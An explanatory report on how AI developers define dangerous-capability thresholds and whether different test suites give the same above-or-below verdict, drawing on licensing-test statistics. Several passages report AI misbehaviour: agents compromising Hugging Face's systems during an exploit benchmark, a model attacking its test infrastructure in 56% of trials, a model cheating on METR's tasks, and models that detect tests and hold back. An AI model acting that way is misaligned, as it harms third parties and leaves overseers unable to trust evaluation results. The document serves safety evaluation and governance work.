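# Whether different dangerous capability tests give the same above-or-below-threshold verdict on an AI model

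## What is a dangerous capability threshold, and how is a model judged to have crossed it?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, or could cause such harm itself when acting without supervision. AI developers run these tests mostly before releasing a model, and to some extent during training. They most often test for hazards from biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers describe in advance a level of ability, called a capability threshold, at which they will add extra protections. They then use the test results to reach a verdict on whether the model is above or below that threshold.

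Developers write their own thresholds and choose their own tests, so two companies worried about the same hazard can use quite different tests. If both report that their models are "below the threshold", a regulator cannot easily tell whether the two statements mean the same thing, because that depends largely on how each company reached its conclusion.

### Thresholds in words

AI developers began publishing frontier safety policies in September 2023, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its own. METR, a research organisation that also tests models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The latest edition (2025) lists twelve developers with a policy by December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA do not.

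Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and to deploy them, where the weapons could do catastrophic damage. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them create known biological or chemical threats. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches "uplift level 1" if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and so adds to the expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift means the extra success that people have with a model than they would without it. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind wordings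 are as METR quoted them in December 2025.

These three thresholds sound similar, but they differ in the people they describe and the baseline they use, if any. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science or engineering degree, OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Google DeepMind describes actors by their resources and does not specify their training. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021 and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, while Anthropic's lower threshold names no baseline. Each developer also has to decide for itself how much help is "significant" or "meaningful".

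None of the three thresholds includes a score that a test could produce. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its policy, arguing that they leave some flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still immature. METR identifies xAI and Magic as exceptions because both rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does include a figure, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but no single test measures that pace.

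Developers also revise the wording of their thresholds. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted, the upper threshold for these weapons concerned help to "moderately resourced state programs". Anthropic (2026) lists a revision in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", and the upper threshold, CB-2, now concerns replacing rare human specialists. Verdicts from 2025 and late 2026 on Anthropic's upper threshold may well therefore refer to different levels of ability.

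These policies began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers have started to build on them. Developers who sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act must define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Under California's Senate Bill 53, large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to assess catastrophic risk. The provisions that METR quotes let developers choose the tests and passing marks.

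### One verdict from start to finish

For example, Anthropic applied the CB-2 threshold to several models in 2026. CB-2 is based on a threat model, which is an account of who might misuse an AI model, for what purpose, and what currently stops them. In this one, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes wants to develop a new chemical or biological weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic thinks the team would have to recruit one of the few specialists in the world (it suggests hundreds) who could carry out such a project. A model crosses CB-2 when it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise".

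Developers test this with tasks that call for some of the same skills as building the weapon, such as answering a question or planning an experiment, because nobody can ask a team to build the weapon itself. The tasks and the rules for marking them make up the test suite. Developers report the results in a system card, the document they publish about a model's testing. The biological suite in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included knowledge questions, long virology exercises, attempts to evade the checks on DNA orders, trials that measured uplift in people, and sessions in which experts probed the model by hand.

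The test suite for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, included a longer exercise. People worked with the model on an assignment about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders marked their reports. These topics were presumably harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.

Testers also have to get the model to do its best, using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning. This is called elicitation. A model that gets one try at a problem it would solve if given five looks safer than it is. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

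The model is then scored on the tasks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the scores for the November exercise from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the previous model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage assignment, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

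Judging whether a score is high or low requires a cut score, the score that the developer takes to mark the threshold. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the CB-2 threshold but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed the verdict.

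Anthropic instead relies mainly on comparison with earlier models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the tests. Opus 5.5 also had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. This seems a sensible way to judge a model that closely resembles the last one, but if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 for the same reason.

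The verdict then determines the safeguards. For models over CB-1, Anthropic's plan includes classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, bounties for people who find ways around the classifiers, and measures against theft of the model. Opus 5.5 was released with the same expanded biological safeguards as the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Safeguards can vary by customer even when the underlying model, and therefore the verdict, is the same. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

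### A crossing in cybersecurity

A model crosses OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. It had rated all its earlier models High or lower. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

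Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser) that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and on the operating system it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

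This is impressive but still falls somewhat short of the wording, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. OpenAI based its conclusion on its investigation "all together", and someone had to judge that success against two hard targets would carry over to others. That judgement was probably reasonable, but OpenAI did not present any single score as decisive.

The label's consequences are much more definite. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High verdict requires safeguards before release, and a Critical verdict requires them during development as well. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to use. For Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, at first restricted its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and added monitors that can stop the model mid-task.

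Companies make these judgments about their own models, and outside testing does not necessarily check them. METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 before release, with ten business days of access and five tasks, to see whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It stated that this work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic's system card described external testing as consistent with the company's own determination. That description is fair, but such consistency is weaker support than a second verdict would be.

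### Two companies, one hazard

Anthropic uses a different mix of tests for the same hazard. It reported results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, and for Mythos 5.2 it also published a score on its own CVE Rediscovery test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 publicly known flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. OpenAI based its case for Astra on ExploitBench, the private set of 20 newer flaws and the experts' attacks on the browser and the operating system.

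The same benchmark can be used to measure different things. thezvi lists ExploitGym among the tests on which Mythos 5.2 improved, solving 341 of 869 tasks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

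ExploitBench is the clearest overlap between the two companies' test suites, and their strongest models perform similarly on it. Astra has a perfect score, and thezvi describes the test as essentially saturated in the results for Mythos 5.2. Yet OpenAI placed Astra above its top cyber threshold, while Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below its own upper tier, which covers fully autonomous operations with "novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". These verdicts don't show that the suites disagree, because the models and thresholds differ, and ExploitBench tests known flaws while both thresholds concern new ones. Testing for disagreement would require running both suites on the same model.

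### Two ways of being wrong

A missed crossing occurs when a developer declares a model below a threshold that it has in fact crossed. The planned safeguards then stay off even though the model has a capability that people can misuse. For CB-2, the potential harm is on the scale of a pandemic. For OpenAI's Critical level, the risk begins before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, while running ExploitGym, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this. It does not attribute the incident to a wrong verdict, but the incident gives some idea of what capable models can do without safeguards.

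The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the developer declares a crossing that has not happened. Users then bear the burden of safeguards for no gain in safety. That burden is real. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and hands them to an older model, even after Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 40% from the previous version. (A classifier that blocks a harmless request makes a mistake about that request. A false alarm is a mistake about the model, and it brings all such blocks with it.)

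Developers have sometimes risked a false alarm by tightening protections before confirming that a model had crossed a threshold. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant biological threshold, so it released the model under the stricter protections, according to the model's system card. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could say only that the model might have crossed a threshold.

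Anthropic's verdicts on AI research in November 2026 are harder to classify. Its threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress, with automation as a plausible cause. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in an amendment to its share prospectus, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sees no contradiction, because the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns where the company expects its research to go. thezvi thinks that Mythos 5.2 itself had crossed the threshold. He cites an estimate of 1.88 times the normal pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that nobody holding such an estimate can rule out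 2. He is right, but the interval does not establish a crossing either. The verdict then depends on which error the company would rather risk, and the wording of the threshold gives no rule for choosing.

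## Does governance need a common scale, or only the same verdict?

Suppose two developers test for the same hazard with different suites, and a regulator wants to treat them equally. The regulator could ask researchers to build a common scale for comparing scores from the two suites, or it could ask only that both suites give the same verdict on the same model. Developers normally run only their own suites on their own models, so the second option means asking whether each model would have landed on the same side of the threshold if the developers had swapped suites.

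The case for asking only for the same verdict goes like this:

Premise 1: A developer's extra duties begin when its model gets the verdict "above", and nothing else in the test results affects them.

Two test suites can give the same verdict on every model even if nobody can convert one suite's scores into the other's.

Premise 3: Making two suites agree on verdicts takes less evidence and less negotiation than building a common scale.

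Conclusion: Regulators should ask for matching verdicts and do without the common scale.

Premise 2 is a mathematical claim that holds under one assumption. The other two premises are claims about how governance works, and they are only partly true.

### The one point that has to match

A model's true score on a suite is the score it would average over all the tasks the suite could have drawn. Let a model's true scores be *a* on suite A and *b* on suite B. If a model with a higher *a* than another always has a higher *b* too, then *b* = *f*(*a*) for some rising curve *f*, although the shape of *f* may be unknown.

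Suite A rates a model "above" when *a* is at least its cut score, *s*. Suite B does so when *b* is at least its own cut score, *t*. Because the curve rises, *a* is at least *s* exactly when *f*(*a*) is at least *f*(*s*). So if *t* = *f*(*s*), the two suites agree on every model, whatever the curve's shape elsewhere. If *t* is higher than *f*(*s*), any model whose true score on B lies between *f*(*s*) and *t* is above the threshold on A and below it on B. If *t* is lower, models between the two values are below the threshold on A and above it on B.

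A common scale needs the value of *f* at every score, since somebody may want to convert any of them. Matching verdicts need only *f*(*s*). (Measured scores wander around true scores, so even perfectly matched cut scores leave some split verdicts.)

The two tests give the same verdicts as long as every model at or above *s* on A is at or above *t* on B, and every other model is below both cut scores. The curve relating the two scores can rise and fall on either side of *s*.

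Here are five invented models, with a cut score of 60% on suite A and 35% on suite B.

| Model | Suite A (cut score 60%) | Suite B (cut score 35%) | Verdict on both suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | below |
| 2 | 45% | 15% | below |
| 3 | 58% | 30% | below |
| 4 | 70% | 40% | above |
| 5 | 90% | 45% | above |

The two tests give the same verdict on all five models, but no straight-line conversion fits the scores. A straight line would need a constant ratio of B differences to A differences. Model 2 beats model 1 by 25 points on A and 10 on B, a ratio of 0.4. Model 3 beats model 2 by 13 points on A and 15 on B, a ratio of about 1.15. Between the last two models the ratio is 0.25.

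Suppose a regulator still uses a straight-line conversion and picks the line that best fits the five models. That line converts the 60% threshold on A into about 29% on B. Model 3 scored 30% on B, so it would now be above the threshold on B but still below it on A, although the two tests previously gave it the same verdict. A curved conversion could avoid this, but fitting the curve would require many more than five models.

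The five matching verdicts in the example do not prove that 60% on A and 35% on B mark the same level of capability, because any cut score on B above 30% and up to 40% would have given the same verdicts. If the curve runs straight between models 3 and 4, 60% on A corresponds to about 32% on B. A sixth model with 62% on A would then score about 33% on B, and so be above the threshold on A but below it on B. This is a cut mismatch, in which two suites' cut scores mark different levels of the same capability. How often it produces opposite verdicts depends on how many models fall between those two levels.

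The most important assumption is that a single curve relates scores on the two suites. It requires any two models with the same true score on A to have the same true score on B, which fails if the suites test different mixtures of skills. There is some evidence of this in cybersecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, that put the model roughly seven months ahead of trend at developing exploits but less clearly ahead at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. A suite of mostly exploit-writing tasks and a suite of mostly bug-hunting tasks could therefore rank two models in opposite orders, and no pair of cut scores could then separate those models the same way on both suites. This is a problem for matching verdicts and at least as bad for a common scale, which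 would have to put each model at one level.

### How far duties depend on the verdict

Premise 1 describes the developers' policies fairly well. Two models released in April 2026 were scored on the same cyber test, but only one was judged against a cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues compare GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. With a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, added safeguards and opened an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so Mythos Preview's higher score triggered nothing under it. Having scores on a common scale for this test made no difference to how the two models were treated under their developers'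 policies.

The premise is weaker for deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected yearly harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. Their baseline is $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year if anyone could use it. To keep the added harm under $1 billion, a rough yardstick they take from California and New York law, a developer would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of what public release allows. For a $500 million limit, the figure would be about 0.74%.

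These numbers are rough. The paper presents its parameter values as the researchers' own calibrated guesses, and the legal figure is for a single incident while the estimate covers a year. The verdict on public release still holds, because the estimate scales with the baseline and even the lowest baseline gives an added harm of over 13 billion dollars, far above the yardstick. The verdict on restricted access for vetted customers is less secure, because the estimate there is below 1 billion dollars at the central baseline but close to 1 billion at the top of the range. A rough scale can therefore give a firm verdict on a model far from the threshold, but choosing between a 1.5% and a 0.74% target for safeguards requires a much better scale.

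### How much easier a matching verdict is

In practice, finding one point on a curve instead of the whole curve saves less work than one might expect, so Premise 3 is less obvious than it sounds.

The point in question lies at a dangerous level of capability, where few models exist and developers are least willing to share them. Testing a hundred weak models on both suites would provide a lot of evidence about the lower part of the curve but very little about *f*(*s*), unless someone assumes a shape for the curve and extrapolates upwards. Making that assumption already means building most of a common scale.

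For their verdicts to match, developers also have to agree on where to set the threshold. Two developers could report scores on a common scale and still disagree about which score is dangerous.

Developers' verdicts are often hard to compare at the moment because their policies leave key terms and assumptions undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these policies and gave every developer less than 25% for how it defined the risk it would tolerate, partly because words like "severe" had no measurable definition. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that many policies compare a new model with earlier AI systems instead of with people working without AI, and that they often don't specify whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026)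 argues that nobody can compare results across experiments without a common way of specifying the attacker. It proposes that developers state their assumptions in a shared format. They could still disagree about which threats matter, but a regulator could at least see why two verdicts differ.

Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much expected harm it adds. The same model could therefore be above OpenAI's threshold and below Google DeepMind's even if both tests are accurate.

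Restating every threshold as an amount of risk would give regulators a common unit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a limit on how much a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold. But several participants at the AI Action Summit said it was difficult to translate between risk and capability thresholds, according to an OECD write-up also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad plausible range and no clear line.

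Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, prefer capability thresholds for the opposite reason. They want experts who see the results to agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold, so they want people to argue about the threshold while designing the test. Their example of a settled threshold is an AI system that writes code able to move through a company's network and cause damage 10% of the time. This advice is sensible, and it does more to produce matching verdicts than statistical methods would, because it fixes what "above" means before anyone has a commercial interest in a particular result.

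The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends testable observations specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met a threshold. Raman and colleagues cite this and ask the same of evaluators "with access to the same resources". Both passages concern several people reading the same evidence, so they don't call for matching verdicts across different test suites. Two developers with different suites have different evidence. Each could have a clear rule that every observer applies in the same way, while the two rules set the threshold at different levels.

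Anterola and colleagues would avoid the problem by giving every company the same test. They propose a minimum threshold and a procedure for measuring it that all companies would share, though each could still set stricter thresholds. For cybersecurity, the lowest level is a yes-or-no test of whether the model can complete the whole TLO attack at all. They argue that this is harder to dispute than a success rate such as 5%, which someone would have to defend. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack even once.

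The paper counts a model as crossing the floor when the lower end of an exact confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero, and presents this rule as protection against a single lucky run. But with the type of interval it uses, one success in the agreed number of attempts puts the lower end above zero, so a single lucky run is still enough. A model that succeeds one time in twenty would cross the floor in about 40% of tests with ten attempts and about 79% of tests with thirty. However, the paper requires the number of attempts, the token budget and the surrounding software to be fixed in advance, which makes the yes-or-no answers comparable.

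Sometimes, though, evaluators can reach a verdict without a reliable score. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or breaking the rules of the task. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, if those attempts were excluded. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is consistent with that conclusion, as it placed the model below even the lower High threshold.

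In this case, two organisations reached compatible verdicts without a usable number from METR's main test. But METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the verdicts weren't independent and still depended on scores.

### Several thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI set more than one threshold for some hazards, and each threshold needs its own matched point. Anterola and colleagues want several cyber floors, ranging from assisted multistep attacks, through finding vulnerabilities without help, to breaking into hardened targets from start to finish. With enough tiers, the matched points begin to trace the whole curve.

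Two or three cut scores are still far fewer points to match than a whole curve, but the higher ones are harder to match accurately. In the five-model example, a second cut score of 80% on suite A would fall between models 4 and 5. The matching cut score on suite B must then be above 40% and no higher than 45%. Because the two strongest models score so close together on suite B, a small error in placing its cut score would be equivalent to a large shift on suite A. Scores tend to flatten out like this as models get close to solving every task they can, and a mistake would do the most harm at the top tier.

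Some top-tier thresholds also have no counterpart in other companies' policies. Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold in the Google DeepMind and Anthropic policies they compared, and no Google DeepMind equivalent of the upper thresholds for biological weapons. They consider agreement achievable at the lower tier, where the three companies' wording already converges to some degree. Matching verdicts are a realistic aim for that tier now, but not for the upper tiers until developers write thresholds that correspond.

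### Warning before the threshold

Safeguards can take months to build, so developers and regulators want to know when a model is getting close to a threshold. A verdict alone doesn't give them this warning, because it stays "below" until the model has crossed, whether the model is one point short or far short.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) prefer evaluations that capture gradual improvement over a plain pass or fail. They describe a safety buffer, in which a developer picks a test result that indicates the model is still some distance from the full threshold, measured in months or computing power. The developer then schedules safeguards using forecasts of when the model will reach the threshold. Gekker and colleagues likewise want scores that show how close a model is to the threshold,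 and tasks easier than the threshold so that developers can see progress towards it. They also want experts to agree on the verdict, which is compatible with wanting graded scores.

In Anthropic's biology trials, a pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden a possible trend toward the threshold. The trials measured how much its models helped people write protocols, with the threshold set in advance at a twofold improvement. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, so a pass-or-fail report would have read "below" both times. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was judged slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so the apparent approach to 2 may have been noise, but a regulator would surely have wanted to see it.

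A defender of matching verdicts can answer that a warning line is another cut score, which regulators could match across test suites in the same way as the main threshold. The UK government recommends setting lower buffer thresholds that trigger action before a model reaches the threshold of concern. Raman and colleagues suggest placing the line for models with openly released weights perhaps halfway to human expert level, and doing more testing whenever a confidence interval overlaps the threshold.

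Governance mostly needs only the same verdict, but a regulator cannot state a warning line as a distance from the threshold and apply it to every suite. Suppose developers must notify the regulator when a model comes within 10% of the cut score. On suite A the warning line is then 54%, and model 3 is over it with 58%. On suite B the line is 31.5%, and the same model is under it with 30%. Both suites put model 3 below the threshold, but only suite A triggers the warning. The regulator would have to find the matching warning line for each suite separately, as it did with the threshold.

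Most of what Shah and colleagues want doesn't require a common scale, however. A developer can track its models' scores on its own test suite and forecast when they will reach its threshold, without converting those scores into a competitor's. The case for graded scores is different from the case for scores that are comparable across developers, though people often use the first to argue for the second.

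### Rates of progress

Thresholds for automated AI research are harder to reconcile with the argument that governance needs only the same verdict, because the three largest companies all define them by speed, and measuring speed requires scores from several dates. OpenAI's threshold refers to a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, and Google DeepMind's to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

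Anterola and colleagues turn this into a formula. They divide the rise in a company's score between two frontier models by the time between their releases, then compare that rate with the rate in an earlier baseline period. A company crosses their threshold if the ratio is at least 5 over at least three months. They take scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Mythos Preview scored 161 and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is about 44 points a year, against a baseline of about 16, so the ratio is roughly 2.7, which is below the threshold.

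Their paper also tries to show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are equivalent. If *r* is the normal yearly progress, a year at double speed yields an extra *r*. Three months at five times normal speed yields an extra 4*r* × 3/12, which is also *r*. But the same extra progress can lead to different verdicts, because the verdict also depends on how fast the progress comes. A company that progressed at exactly double speed for a year would meet Anthropic's test of speed but never come near the fivefold speed in OpenAI's.

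The scale matters even more here than the wording. Suppose the five invented models are successive releases from one developer, six months apart. Both suites give the same verdict on every model, but progress is speeding up on suite A, where the last two gains are 12 and then 20 points, and slowing down on suite B, where they are 10 and then 5.

A ratio of speeds is the same on two scales only if a straight line converts one into the other, because then the slope of the line cancels. Two tests can give matching verdicts at a threshold without being related this way, as in the five-model example. The same problem can arise between two versions of one index. Anthropic computed its own version of the Epoch index for Mythos Preview from a different selection of benchmarks, and warned that its scores were not directly comparable with the public ones. Anterola and colleagues are somewhat reassured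 by earlier work, which found that the slope over time changes little with the choice of benchmarks. If that continues to hold, companies may not need identical tests to agree about speed, but they will still need scores on which equal differences represent equal changes in capability.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Two suites can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose harm actually becomes likely at the capability level of model 2 in the example. Both suites place models 2 and 3 below the threshold, so their verdicts match, but both models are missed crossings. Psychometrics measures agreement between tests separately from agreement with the truth.

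There are reasons to expect different AI tests to share errors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. A model that holds back whenever it detects a test could score low on every suite.

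Two developers could also agree that a dangerous model is safe because neither used elicitation techniques that bring out its full abilities. Shah and colleagues mention researchers who raised a model's performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with techniques such as letting it use tools and reason step by step.

This is a serious objection to trusting verdicts, but it does not support a common scale. Researchers would build the scale from the same suites, so a model that hid its abilities on both would still get a low score on it. Evidence from outside the suites helps, such as incidents, trials with people, or experts probing the model by hand. The UK government's guidance similarly warns that predefined tests are unlikely to detect every risk reliably, and suggests that developers also consider unexpected observations and expert forecasts.

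A rule that rewarded agreement might make shared error worse. The easiest way for two developers to match verdicts is to copy each other's tasks and methods, and then the second suite is no longer an independent check on the first. When two quite different suites give different verdicts on a model, that is a reason to examine it more closely. Regulators who ask for matching verdicts should want developers to agree on what the threshold means, but should leave them free to test for it in different ways.

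### What to ask developers for

None of the works discussed here argues for replacing a common scale with matching verdicts from separate test suites. Anterola and colleagues come closest, with their yes-or-no floor, but they want everyone to run the same test. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, is closer to favoring a common scale. It says that existing tests are specific to one vendor or one capability, or produce measurements that nobody can combine into one profile, while governance proposals assume that comparable third-party measurements already exist.

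Whether the complaint matters depends on the use. The uses divide roughly as follows.

| What the regulator wants to do | What it needs from two different suites |
|---|---|
| Switch on safeguards at one threshold | One matched cut score |
| Apply several tiers of safeguards | One matched cut score for each tier |
| Get notice before a crossing | A matched warning line, or each developer's own scores and forecasts |
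| Decide how strong safeguards should be | An estimate of the size of the risk |
| Decide whose model to inspect first | Scores that convert from one suite to the other, at least near the threshold |
| Detect that progress is speeding up | Scores on scales that a straight line can convert |
| Find out whether "below" is true | Evidence from outside both suites |

The inspection row covers the case most likely to come up in ordinary work. Suppose a regulator has one inspection team, and one developer reports 58% on suite A while another reports 31% on suite B. Both models are below their cut scores, and the matching verdicts don't show which is closer. The first model is 2 points short and the second is 4 points short, which makes the first look more urgent. But if the curve is straight between models 3 and 4, 31% on suite B corresponds to about 59% on suite A, so the second model is closer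 and the team should visit its developer.

Thresholds are at present used mainly to decide when to switch on safeguards, and for that purpose there is a good argument that regulators should require test suites to agree only on the verdict. This doesn't justify developers reporting only the verdict, since a developer that already has the scores can share them with little effort, and regulators will need them for most of the other rows in the table.

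## How do educational and licensing tests measure whether two tests give the same verdict?

A candidate who fails a licensing exam by one mark might have passed with a different set of questions. Since the 1970s, exam boards have estimated how often this happens, using statistics about the pass or fail verdict rather than the score.

Three American professional associations, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), have jointly published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966 (NCME, *Testing Standards*). Under Standard 2.16 of the 2014 edition, anyone who uses a test to sort people into categories should estimate the percentage "who would be classified in the same way on two replications of the procedure" (quoted in Wolkowitz and Smith, 2024, *A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates*). The standard sets no minimum percentage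 and leaves the method open. The wording may change, since *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards* refers to a revision process.

### Two sittings, four outcomes

Decision consistency is the probability that two tests, or two sittings of one test, give the same verdict. In the textbook case, the examinee takes two parallel forms, which are different sets of questions that measure the same thing with the same difficulty and precision. The examinee takes both forms under identical conditions and does not remember the first when taking the second.

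Each examinee then falls into one of four groups. Wolkowitz and Smith give an example with 100 examinees:

| | Pass second form | Fail second form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass first form | 90 | 2 | 92 |
| Fail first form | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The raw agreement rate, *P*, is the share of examinees who get the same verdict twice:

*P* = (90 + 5) / 100 = 0.95

If an examinee has the same probability *p* of passing each of two forms of a test, and luck on one form doesn't affect luck on the other, the probability of getting the same verdict on both is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 0.82 for an examinee with a 90% chance of passing and 0.5 for one with a 50% chance. The group's decision consistency is the average of these probabilities across examinees. Under these assumptions it cannot fall below 0.5, the level expected if every verdict were a coin toss, so a consistency of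 0.75 is only halfway between that level and perfect agreement.

Decision accuracy is the probability that a verdict matches the one the examinee's true score would give. Decision consistency is the probability that two verdicts agree. If an examinee's true score is above the cut score and they have an 80% chance of passing any one form, accuracy is 80% but consistency is only 68% (0.64 for passing twice plus 0.04 for failing twice). Consistency is lower here because chance can affect either of the two verdicts. Lee (2005), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model*, shows that accuracy is higher than consistency for any examinee who gets the right verdict more than half the time.

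The name "accuracy" is slightly misleading because the true score is a test-taker's average score on this kind of test. A licensing board that tests the wrong skills or sets the cut score too low can therefore have a test with high accuracy and still license people who can't do the job.

### Agreement by chance

Some agreement would happen even if the test measured nothing. Kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1960 to compare two judges, subtracts it. Let *C* be the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how many people pass each form. Then:

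kappa = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

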